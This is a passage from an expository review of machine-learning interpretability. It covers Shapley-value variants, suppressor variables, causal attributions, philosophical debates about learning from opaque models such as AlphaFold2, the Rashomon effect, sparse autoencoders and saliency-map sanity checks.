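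So a method that follows the model can also be informative about the data, if the model reflects the correlations. But spreading credit doesn't identify causes. In the two-input example, the observational method gives 0.4 to an input that has no effect on the output, and an unimportant gene can get credit in the same way if it is correlated with an important one. This is acceptable in a shortlist for laboratory tests, where missing a gene may be worse than wasting an experiment. It is unclear whether the result extends to deep networks, since both the models and the simulated drug response were linear.

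### Credit for inputs that the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues reject the observational version. They distinguish a feature of a real object, such as a person's weight, from the number entered into the program. Weight may have complicated causal relations with other features in the world, but within the program the inputs cause the output and do not cause each other. They conclude that to find an input's effect, one should set its value directly and leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, as the interventional version does. This intervention changes only the number in the computer, so the argument neither requires nor provides knowledge of causes in the world.

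SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, was introduced in 2017 with an observational definition but used interventional averages as an easier approximation. Others then tried to make the approximation more accurate. Janzing and colleagues also wanted to prevent this, because they thought the interventional averages were right and the definition was wrong.

They supported this with experiments on linear models, including some fitted to smartphone sensor data, and found much smaller errors with the interventional version. But they measured error as the distance from βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the interventional credit, so the experiments can show how far apart the two versions are but not which is the better explanation.

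In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) state the objection as a condition they call Dummy, under which an input that never affects the model's output should get no credit. They trained a Lasso model on ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three, but the observational method also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden input.

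Shapley's original conditions allow this. Under one of them, an employee who contributes nothing gets no credit, but that condition applies to v rather than f. In the two-input example, learning x₂ changes the observational v from 0 to 0.8, so x₂ counts as a contributor. Shapley proved that only one rule is fair once v has been chosen, so his proof can't justify the choice of v.

Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor wants to know whether the program uses x₂, so a credit of 0.4 for x₂ would be a false alarm. The same credit would be a useful warning in Chen, Janizek and colleagues' bias detection, where the question is whether the program's decisions vary with x₂.

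The observational version also faces a practical objection when it uses only the cases in the dataset. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values for weight, blood pressure and so on, then fixing any one of them leaves only that patient. Whichever input comes first in the order gets all the credit, and each input is equally likely to come first, so they all get equal credit whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients helps, but the credits then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

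They propose replacing unknown inputs with the values from a single reference case, the baseline. Inputs that the model ignores then get no credit, but the credit for other inputs depends heavily on the baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that includes sex, with a baseline of zero for every input. A man's sex gets a credit of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if women are, though the model's predictions are the same. With images, black pixels get no credit under a black baseline, even if the object is black.

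### Combinations that never occur

The interventional version has the opposite fault of running the model on cases that are rare or impossible. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it combines x₁ = 1 with values of x₂ from the whole population, and about 16% of these are below −1. Only about 0.1% of real cases with x₁ = 1 have an x₂ below −1.

Odd combinations of inputs are harmless for f = x₁, and any linear model extends to them predictably, but a deep network may not. Training makes its outputs sensible on cases like those in the training data, but elsewhere they can be almost anything. Two networks that agree on every real patient could therefore get different interventional credits because they disagree about impossible patients. Freiesleben and König made a similar objection to LIME.

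In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Christopher Frye and colleagues conclude that the evidence is against using impossible inputs, and offer two ways to estimate observational credits for complex data. The first is to train a network to fill in the unknown inputs with plausible values, and the second is to train one to predict the original model's output from any subset of the inputs. With either method, the explanation depends on how well this additional network is trained. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider these two approaches the most promising, and report that the second has been more accurate in practice. They also note that both are hard to check, because the true conditional averages are unknown except in very simple cases.

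People don't necessarily prefer explanations that use realistic inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) asked analysts to judge several versions of the Shapley value. The version they rated clearest draws every unknown input independently, so it produces even more impossible combinations than the usual interventional version. This finding is about clarity, and a clear explanation can still describe how the model behaves on cases that will never occur.

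### Is the Shapley value the wrong tool?

Some critics don't think a better choice of v would be enough. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that the approach has mathematical properties people wouldn't expect of an explanation and falls short of what people want explanations to do. They advise against using it except in narrow settings where the credits have a clear meaning.

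A simple case supports them, even with independent inputs. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare f = x₁x₂ with g = ½(x₁ + x₂). When both inputs are +1, both models output 1, and both versions of the Shapley value give each input ½. But changing x₁ to −1 lowers f to −1 and g only to 0. A user who sees credits of ½ and ½ can't tell what would happen if an input changed, because the credits combine an input's own effect with its interactions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) likewise states that the Shapley value alone can't capture interaction or correlation.

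*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a logical test of relevance and finds models for which exactly computed Shapley values give credit to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends this to arbitrarily many functions with yes-or-no inputs. These results show that the Shapley value doesn't measure logical relevance. How serious that is depends on whether the user wanted to know about relevance or average contributions.

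Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two versions isn't a fatal flaw, since each has a proper use. Chen, Covert and colleagues add that many other explanation methods have the same difficulty with correlated inputs, as do the weights of an ordinary linear model. Both replies answer the complaint about multiple versions, but not the one about interactions.

Recent work increasingly recommends that researchers disclose their choices. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Without knowing which definition of v a study used, a reader can't tell whether an input has high credit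 because the model uses it or only because it is correlated with something the model uses.

### Inputs that help without being informative

The dispute between the two versions mostly concerns inputs that the model ignores. The converse case is a suppressor variable, an input that the model relies on even though it is unrelated to the outcome on its own. Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed in 2014 that suppressors can make even a linear model's weights misleading.

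Suppose a camera measures how bright an object is. Its reading is x₁ = s + d, where s is the object's brightness and d is the effect of the lighting. A second reading, from a blank part of the background, measures only the lighting, so x₂ = d. Let s and d be independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance. The target is s, and the best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers s perfectly. The model relies on x₂, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting s.

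If x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 0.

| Known inputs | Observational v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The observational value for x₁ is 0.5 because, on average, the object and the lighting contribute equally to a reading of 1. The interventional credits are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, while the observational credits are 0.25 and −0.25. Changing the definition of v shrinks the suppressor's credit but doesn't remove it.

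The interventional answer describes the model exactly, since the model does subtract x₂. The observational answer is also true of the data in a limited sense. Someone who knows that x₁ = 1 expects s to be 0.5, and should lower this to 0 on learning that x₂ = 1. But because s and d are independent, it would be a mistake to conclude that bright backgrounds go with dark objects.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a range of methods on a similar two-class problem. LIME, integrated gradients (which add up a model's gradients on the way from a baseline to the input), partial dependence plots, counterfactual explanations and both versions of the Shapley value all gave the suppressor some importance. Ranking the inputs and keeping only the top ones wouldn't help, because the suppressor can have more than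 twice the weight of the informative input. "Pixel flipping", a common check on heatmaps that removes inputs and measures how much worse the model gets, would also give the suppressor importance, so a method can pass a standard test of faithfulness because it credits a suppressor.

In earlier simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in many methods. It also says the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields, and recommends testing methods on realistic simulated data from the relevant field.

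This ambiguity matters for debugging. If an explanation of the X-ray network gives high credit to the metal token that identifies the hospital, the network may be using the hospital to predict pneumonia, as Zech and colleagues found. Or it may be using the token to correct for differences between the hospitals' machines, which would be useful even if pneumonia were equally common at both. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that attributions alone can't distinguish a watermark that works as a suppressor from one that works as a shortcut. They add that a model that has learned to remove unwanted variation doesn't necessarily do worse on data without the suppressor. Comparing the rates of pneumonia at the two hospitals would help to show how the network is using the token.

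Suppressors can also mislead people who act on an explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to change to alter the decision. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the suggested change may be to a suppressor. In the loan example, making that change could lower the predicted risk of default without making the applicant more likely to repay.

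### Can a method leave suppressors out?

Wilming and colleagues propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Some methods meet this condition in their example, including Haufe and colleagues' "pattern", which replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the model's output. For the camera, the covariance of x₂ with f is the covariance of d with s, which is zero. The covariance of x₁ with f is the variance of s, so x₁ gets all the importance.

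The condition is too strict as a general definition. Martin and Haufe use a product of two inputs to show that considering inputs one at a time isn't enough. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither is associated with the outcome x₁x₂, though together they determine it. A definition that rules out the background reading would also rule out both x₁ and x₂.

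Extending the pattern to non-linear models is harder. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) starts with a linear approximation around one case, such as LIME's, and converts its weights into a pattern. On XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial tasks with known answers, this method consistently did better than others and gave less credit to suppressors.

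*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) investigates another approach, removing the correlations before training. If the camera reported s and d separately, the model would be f = s, and both versions of the Shapley value would give the lighting no credit. But removing correlations isn't enough to find s and d, because the mixtures s + d and s − d are also uncorrelated, and a model that receives them has to use both to compute s. Choosing the right pair takes some knowledge of how the readings were produced.

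Martin and Haufe therefore build causal knowledge into the calculation. In their main example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. They simulate glucose as

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in effect in grams, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes. With a glucose reading of 129, a patient who ate 10 grams almost certainly has diabetes, because a healthy person's reading would be about 89. A patient who ate 110 grams almost certainly doesn't, because the breakfast fully explains the reading. Observational Shapley values therefore give large breakfasts a negative credit, as if they protected against diabetes.

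Breakfast and diabetes are independent in this simulation, but both affect glucose. Once someone knows the glucose reading, learning about one changes what they should believe about the other. Statisticians call this collider bias. Martin and Haufe avoid it by changing how the calculation treats the inputs that come before i in the order. Instead of observing them, it sets them by a hypothetical intervention in the world:

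v(i, S) = E[ Y | Xᵢ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ],

where do(S) means setting the inputs in S by force, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Averaging v(i, S) with the usual Shapley weights gives the credit for i. If someone sets a patient's glucose artificially, it no longer carries any information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. Knowing about breakfast still helps in interpreting a natural glucose reading, but that improvement now counts towards glucose.

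If x₂ is treated as the lighting itself, the same calculation for the camera gives x₁ a credit of 0.25 and x₂ a credit of 0. This removes the suppressor's credit, but the credits no longer add up to the output of 0. Martin and Haufe accept this because their method deliberately treats the input under study differently from the others. The method also divides the expected outcome rather than the output of a particular model, so a developer couldn't use it to find out that the model uses the background reading.

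Their method needs a diagram of what causes what and assumes there are no hidden common causes. If the diagram is wrong, the credits can be wrong too. In a second simulated example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and the causal version corrected this. They also applied it to real measurements of eight proteins, where it removed some negative credits that they attribute to collider bias. The protein data came with an established causal diagram, which few datasets have. Images pose a further problem because a causal diagram requires each variable to mean the same thing in every case, and a pixel may show a lung in one scan and a rib in the next.

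## Can a model nobody understands teach us about the world?

Causal Shapley values improve on ordinary ones by using what people already know about causes. But scientists often turn to a deep network because they know little about a subject, and they can't follow the network's calculations either. Philosophers disagree about whether a model that nobody understands can help anyone understand the world.

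### Schelling's coins and three opaque networks

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model nobody understands can teach us about the world. She holds that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and that opacity does little to prevent understanding.

Her argument starts with a model that is easy to understand. In 1971, Thomas Schelling simulated a neighbourhood with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

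The model shows that people's preferences about their neighbours could produce segregation even without racist institutions. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. Explaining why actual cities are segregated (a how-actually explanation) also requires evidence that people move for such reasons. Researchers found some only about twenty years later, and they could not have got it by studying the model more closely. It also doesn't matter which programming language someone uses to run the model, or whether they use a computer at all.

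Sullivan accepts that people would learn little from a model if they knew nothing about it except its inputs and outputs. But she thinks that deep networks are less opaque than that, because developers know how they trained and tested them, and saliency maps give a rough idea of what matters to the output. She then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong, at least for white skin, which made up most of the training data.
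- Deep Patient, developed at Mount Sinai, learned from the records of over 700,000 patients to predict 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which makes the link weaker.
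- The third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers saw this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But some of what the network uses is grooming and the way people pose for a profile, which have nothing to do with hormones. Here the link is very weak.

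She concludes that doctors can learn about skin cancer from the first network, while the third reveals nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

### How much understanding is enough?

Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, agree that links matter, but point out that this doesn't make opacity harmless. All three of Sullivan's networks are opaque, so comparing them can't show what a more transparent network would add.

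Räz and Beisbart also reject Sullivan's comparison of deep networks with simpler programs. Sullivan says that a climate modeller needn't know how a computer calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Räz and Beisbart reply that this is true only because the modeller knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a similar definition of the function that correctly recognises handwritten digits. The standard collection of labelled digits has 70,000 pictures, while there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Schelling's rule is also short enough for people to reason about, whereas a network learns its rules from data. Saliency maps don't make up for this, since each covers only one picture, and some popular methods have failed tests of whether their maps depend on what the network learned.

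Räz and Beisbart's main objection concerns the meaning of "understanding". Someone has explanatory understanding if they know, at least roughly, why something happens. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected, and it can consist of knowing correlations. Sullivan's networks offer accurate predictions, possible explanations and ideas for further research, but a doctor could have all of these without knowing why anyone develops schizophrenia. Räz and Beisbart even question whether Deep Patient offers a possible explanation, since it shows how one can predict diseases from medical records, which is a fact about prediction rather than disease. They conclude that Sullivan's claim holds for a weak kind of understanding but not for explanatory understanding.

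Räz and Beisbart argue that opacity does hinder explanatory understanding, because a network whose success nobody can explain may be right for the wrong reasons. Researchers still can't fully explain why deep networks do well on new examples. The same designs can memorise pictures with randomly shuffled labels, so an inability to memorise can't explain why they learn general patterns from pictures with ordinary labels. Räz and Beisbart hope for theorems that bound a network's error on new examples, since a network with such a guarantee would probably not rely on misleading correlations.

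The X-ray network that Zech and colleagues studied gives reason to doubt this. A guarantee about new scans from the same two hospitals would have raised confidence in the network, even though the network relied on telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues discovered this reliance by investigating what their networks used. One could call that a better understanding of the model or of its link to pneumonia, and Räz and Beisbart themselves say that the two can't be neatly separated.

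### Does the network contain an explanation?

In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Beisbart went further and set out what explanatory understanding requires. A scientist may train a network and use it to predict that something will happen. To understand why it happens, the scientist needs an explanation that is correct in its main respects and includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The scientist must also accept the explanation for good reasons and be able to use it, for instance to work out what would have happened in slightly different conditions.

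A network that forecasts the weather provides a sort of argument, but one that mentions no law, cause or mechanism. Its premises are today's temperatures and pressures and the claim that the weather develops according to a function f, and its conclusion is tomorrow's values. A conventional simulation has laws built in, namely the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The network may have learned something equivalent, but nobody can tell without investigating it. A scientist who doesn't know whether the network contains an explanation can't accept or use that explanation.

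This is also why Beisbart thinks a strong link is not enough. Evidence that a network accurately tracks the correlations in its subject doesn't show that the network contains an explanation of them.

Researchers sometimes find a law in a network. Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then recovered Newton's law of gravitation by searching for a formula that matched the network's internal values. But Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

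Beisbart is more optimistic about running a model many times with different inputs. Knüsel and Baumberger did this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that predicted global temperatures. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included human influences on the climate. This points to a human cause, and nobody had to look inside the model to find this, which supports Sullivan. But the inference works only if the model has captured the relationship correctly and changing the input doesn't alter some other cause that the model leaves out. To be confident of both conditions, scientists must already know a lot about the climate.

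Boge and Mosig take a position between the two sides. They agree with Räz and Beisbart that scientists need to know which features a network has picked up, but they don't think this requires understanding how the network works in general. In their view, scientists must instead grasp an interpretable representation of what the network found, such as the quantities that data planing identified in the particle collisions.

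### The case of AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2, a deep network from Google DeepMind, is a good test of these positions because it is opaque but has strong links to evidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive, and by 2020 scientists had collected about 170,000 shapes. The AlphaFold systems have since predicted more than 200 million. Two of their developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

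The prize committee credited AlphaFold2's developers with solving a 50-year-old problem. The science writer Philip Ball had objected in 2020 that the algorithm "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it". The committee meant predicting which shape a protein chain will take, while Ball meant explaining why and how it folds into that shape, which AlphaFold2 doesn't do.

Boge and Mosig use AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Sullivan, because it doesn't explain folding even though a great deal of good evidence connects it to real proteins. A defender of Sullivan could reply that the strength of a link depends on the question. The evidence connects the network's outputs to the final shapes of proteins, but not the steps of its calculation to the steps of folding, so the link is still weak for questions about folding. But nobody can strengthen that link without finding out what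 the calculation represents, which would make the network less opaque. A defender who replies this way can still claim that links matter, but can no longer claim that opacity doesn't matter.

Räz and Beisbart's distinction fits the case better. According to Boge and Mosig, AlphaFold2 has improved people's understanding of protein shapes but not of how proteins fold.

Beisbart asks whether the network nevertheless contains an explanation, and it may contain part of one. Roney and Ovchinnikov reported evidence in 2022 that AlphaFold2 has learned some of the physics that governs which shapes a protein can take. If scientists could read this physics from the network's activations, they could use it to narrow down the possible mechanisms of folding, but Boge and Mosig say that methods for reading it are at an early stage.

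Boge and Mosig's own proposal does better on a smaller question. AlphaFold2 gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. Guo and colleagues treated these scores as a measure of how flexible each part is, compared them with physical simulations of moving proteins, and found them informative. This didn't require knowing how the network computes the scores. But Boge and Mosig acknowledge that the information about why parts are flexible came from the simulations.

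Annika Schuster describes a more indirect way of learning from the network. She agrees that its opacity limits what it can directly contribute to an explanation of folding. But in a review of scientific articles, she finds that biologists have used its predictions as data to develop their own explanations of other things in protein biology.

Some philosophers ask whether the predictions even count as knowledge. Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, presents three plausible claims that can't all be true:

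- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is also scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge can't be something that no human being has any way of accessing.

Zakharova rejects the last claim and argues that the principles AlphaFold implicitly uses can be part of scientific knowledge even if no scientist knows them, as long as they play the right role in the collective work of science.

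The second claim is also questionable. To defend it, Zakharova compares relying on AlphaFold's track record to claiming to know that a lottery ticket will lose because most tickets do. But AlphaFold's prediction depends on the particular protein, while every ticket has the same odds. Even if the hidden principles counted as knowledge, that would not settle the dispute about understanding, because people can't explain folding with a principle they can't state.

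### Why the whole model can represent what its weights do not

Sullivan leaves open what counts as an adequate link. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives a statistical answer for models that learn from labelled examples, provided the examples are independent and come from the same process.

Like Boge, they contrast networks with traditional models, in which every part stands for something. They illustrate the contrast with a fictional researcher, Laura, who uses real data from two Portuguese schools to study how language skills relate to mathematical skills. Grades run from 0 to 20. Her first model is

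predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77x,

where x is a student's grade in Portuguese minus the average of 12.55. Both numbers have a meaning. A student with an average grade in Portuguese should expect 10.46 in mathematics, and each extra point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points. A student with 15 in Portuguese should therefore expect about 12.3. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 runs from 0.63 to 0.91.

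Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available information, including age, study time and parents' education. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, which means the typical error falls from 4 points to about 3. The network has both more inputs and a more flexible form, so we can't tell from the improvement which of the two helped.

She can't read the network's weights the way she read the 0.77. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights. The number of layers reflects rules of thumb and test results rather than anything about students. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that closer study would reveal a meaning for every part. For example, one unit in a well-known image network responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Some training methods also make a network less dependent on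 any single unit.

The function as a whole is different, because training pushes it towards a definite target. Let m(x) be the average outcome among all cases with inputs x. For any model f,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²].

The first term on the right is the error of the best possible model, and it does not depend on f. The second term is zero only if f matches m. The lower the squared error, the closer f is to m, which describes the students rather than the network. The target depends on the loss. It is the median outcome for absolute error, and the probability of "yes" for the loss usually used for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

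Scientists can therefore learn something about the world from a network even if none of its weights stands for anything, but they have to ask a question that could be answered using m.

### From a question to an answer in five steps

Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. State the question about the phenomenon in mathematical terms. Laura asks what mathematics grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese, or E[Y | Xₚ], where Xₚ is the Portuguese grade.
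2. Check whether the best possible model could answer it, if necessary with extra information about how the inputs are distributed. The best model predicts from all the inputs, so Laura must average out the others: E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ].
3. Choose a descriptor, which is a calculation that would extract the right answer from the best model and a nearly right answer from a model close to it.
4. Estimate the descriptor from the trained model and the available data.
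5. Work out how uncertain the estimate is.

Laura's descriptor is a conditional partial dependence plot. It averages the predictions only over students with the grade in question, unlike an ordinary partial dependence plot. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend conditional methods, including observational Shapley values, for learning about the world because they avoid unrealistic combinations of inputs.

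For the fourth step, Laura needs enough students with each grade. She makes six extra copies of the data, with all the Portuguese grades shifted up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points, because students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. This judgement moves the plot slightly towards an ordinary partial dependence plot, since a student who got 12 now also counts among those with 15.

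The curve suggests that the expected mathematics grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17. The linear model could not have shown this, since it assumes each point in Portuguese makes the same difference. But very few students scored below 8, so Laura has to check the uncertainty before she believes the result.

The curve can be wrong because the network only approximates the best model and because the data used to compute the curve are finite. Laura estimates both errors by resampling, which means repeating the analysis on different samples of the data and seeing how much the curve changes. The 95% confidence bands are narrow between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, mostly because different samples produce different networks. She can therefore trust the relationship in the middle, but the flat ends of the curve may be wrong. The bands may also be too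 narrow, because resampling can underestimate the variation. They assume that the learning method would be right on average over many datasets, which nobody can test.

A simpler approach would be to average the actual mathematics grades of students with each Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim that this example needs machine learning. They recommend their procedure when inputs are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or still in the future, because a model can then predict the missing outcomes. They advise scientists to use another method if it is more reliable.

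They also distinguish learning from a model from auditing it. An auditor distrusts the model, compares it with known facts or legal standards, and may want to know how it handles impossible inputs. A scientist has to trust the model enough to learn from it. They say this trust is reasonable only after several rounds of auditing, which in the X-ray case would have given researchers a chance to find the problem with the hospitals.

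### When many models predict equally well

Laura gets different curves from different networks that perform about equally well. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. An explanation may therefore describe only one arbitrary model among many.

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature s, giving readings x₁ = s + e₁ and x₂ = s + e₂. The temperature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The errors have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01, and are independent of s and each other. One model predicts the temperature as x₁ and another as x₂. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01, but they rely on different inputs. How much this difference matters depends on the question the models are used to answer.

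| | Model x₁ | Model x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared error after shuffling x₁ among the records | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| Slope of the ordinary partial dependence plot for x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Slope of the conditional partial dependence plot for x₁ | 1 | 0.99 |

Someone who saw only the second model might conclude that the first thermometer is unrelated to the temperature. But the conditional plots agree almost perfectly, because each thermometer's reading predicts the other's well.

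This holds more generally for squared error. If two models each have an error within ε of the lowest possible, each model's predictions differ from m by at most √ε in root mean square. The two models therefore differ from each other by at most 2√ε, which is an average squared difference of at most 4ε. Averaging the predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade can't increase this difference, so the conditional curves must also be close.

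However, the limit applies to an average over real cases, so two models can still make very different predictions for rare ones, such as students who scored below 8. Scientists also don't usually know ε. An error of 8.9 could mean that Laura's network is poor, or that the available information is a weak predictor of mathematics grades. Models that are equally far from the best one can also have different conditional curves.

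Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) suggest studying many good models at once. They shuffle an input's values among the records and measure a model's reliance on that input by how much its error grows. They then report the lowest and highest reliance among all the models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a good reference model. For the first thermometer, the range would run from little or no reliance, which shows that good predictions don't require it, to very heavy reliance, which shows that it is informative. A scientist who examined only one model could miss either fact.

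### From associations to causes

Even a perfect version of Laura's curve would only describe an association. Students with high grades in Portuguese may also study more or have better-educated parents. We can use the curve to predict the mathematics grade of someone with a high grade in Portuguese, but it doesn't show whether lessons in Portuguese would improve that person's mathematics. It is even further from showing whether a particular student would have done better in mathematics after extra lessons as a child.

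Freiesleben and colleagues describe special conditions under which a model can support causal conclusions. For example, an ordinary partial dependence plot can do so if the other inputs account for every common cause of the Portuguese grade and the mathematics grade, and none of those inputs is an effect of the Portuguese grade. In that case, averaging the best model's predictions with everyone's Portuguese grade set to v gives the average mathematics grade that would result if someone actually set all the Portuguese grades to v.

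The right descriptor therefore depends on the question. In the earlier example, the model uses x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The conditional plot for x₂ has a slope of 0.8, while the ordinary plot is flat. If the model matches m and the causal assumptions hold, the conditional plot shows what to expect when we observe a higher x₂, and the ordinary plot shows that raising x₂ would change nothing. But the ordinary plot depends partly on predictions for combinations of inputs that are rare in the data, where even a good model may be wrong. The assumptions about common causes also have to come from outside the model.

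Scientists must be able to state their question, causal or not, in terms of the model's inputs. Laura could do this because her inputs were grades and facts about students. A doctor who wants to know about fluid in a lung can't ask about it in terms of single pixels. Freiesleben and colleagues say scientists would need a way to translate such concepts into pixels. These translations are hard to find, though deep learning may help.

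## Do learned features belong to the model or to the data?

A doctor who wants to know about fluid in a lung needs a way to get from pixels to fluid. A trained network may contain one, because its layers turn pixels into activations, and some of these seem to match things that people have words for. But nobody observes a learned feature directly. Researchers infer it from activations, and what they find could be any of three things:

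- A variable the model computes with, as a program might store a patient's age and use it later.
- A property of the inputs, present in the scans or sentences whatever network processes them.
- A product of the method, like the neat clusters that t-SNE can draw from data with hardly any.

A feature can come from training, the inputs, the method used to find it, or more than one of these, but each origin leads to a different prediction. If training created the feature, replacing the trained weights with random numbers should make it disappear. If it is a property of the inputs, other networks should be able to learn it. If it is a product of the method, it may change with the method even when the model and the data stay the same.

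### From single units to sparse autoencoders

The simplest place to look for a feature is a single unit. Boge describes a 2017 study by Bau and colleagues, who used pictures in which every pixel had a label, such as "dog". They marked the regions where a unit was unusually active and measured how much those regions overlapped with the pixels for each label. A unit whose strongest activations mostly covered dogs counted as a dog detector.

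Many units fit no single label, like the one that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a layer can represent more patterns than it has units, by giving each pattern a direction instead of its own unit. Suppose a layer with two units represents three patterns by the directions

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

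The first unit reacts to all three patterns, so its activation is hard to interpret. But if only one pattern is usually present at a time, the activations nearly always lie along one of three lines, and finding those lines identifies the patterns.

A sparse autoencoder searches for such lines. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it approximates the activations a by â, a sum of directions d, each multiplied by a coefficient z that is zero or positive. There are usually many more directions than units. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

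‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large or numerous z's. In the example, the activations (1, 0) equal both φ₁ and 2φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only one pattern. A newer design called TopK replaces the second term by keeping only the k largest z's.

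A feature in this sense consists of a direction d and a coefficient z, which shows where the feature is active. Researchers label the feature after finding it, usually by showing a language model the passages that activate it most and asking for a description. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where else the feature is active. A good score doesn't show that the model being studied uses the feature, or that no other description would fit. If a feature responds to pictures of aeroplanes in flight, both "aeroplane" and "sky" might score well.

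The penalty can also affect which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a model represents two patterns by directions at right angles, but in the data they always occur together, each with a strength of 1. Using a separate feature for each pattern gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature whose direction is halfway between them gives the same activations with z = √2, and a penalty of only about 1.4λ. The autoencoder would therefore tend to merge the two patterns, even if the model can treat them separately. The resulting feature depends on the model, the data and the penalty.

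### Heatmaps that survive a scrambled network

Researchers first used randomisation to test heatmaps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original.

Heatmaps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each pixel, changed substantially. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its heatmaps barely changed, even when the network had lost everything it had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

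In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 7 might be labelled a 3. The networks memorised over 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still gave plausible heatmaps that highlighted most of the digit.

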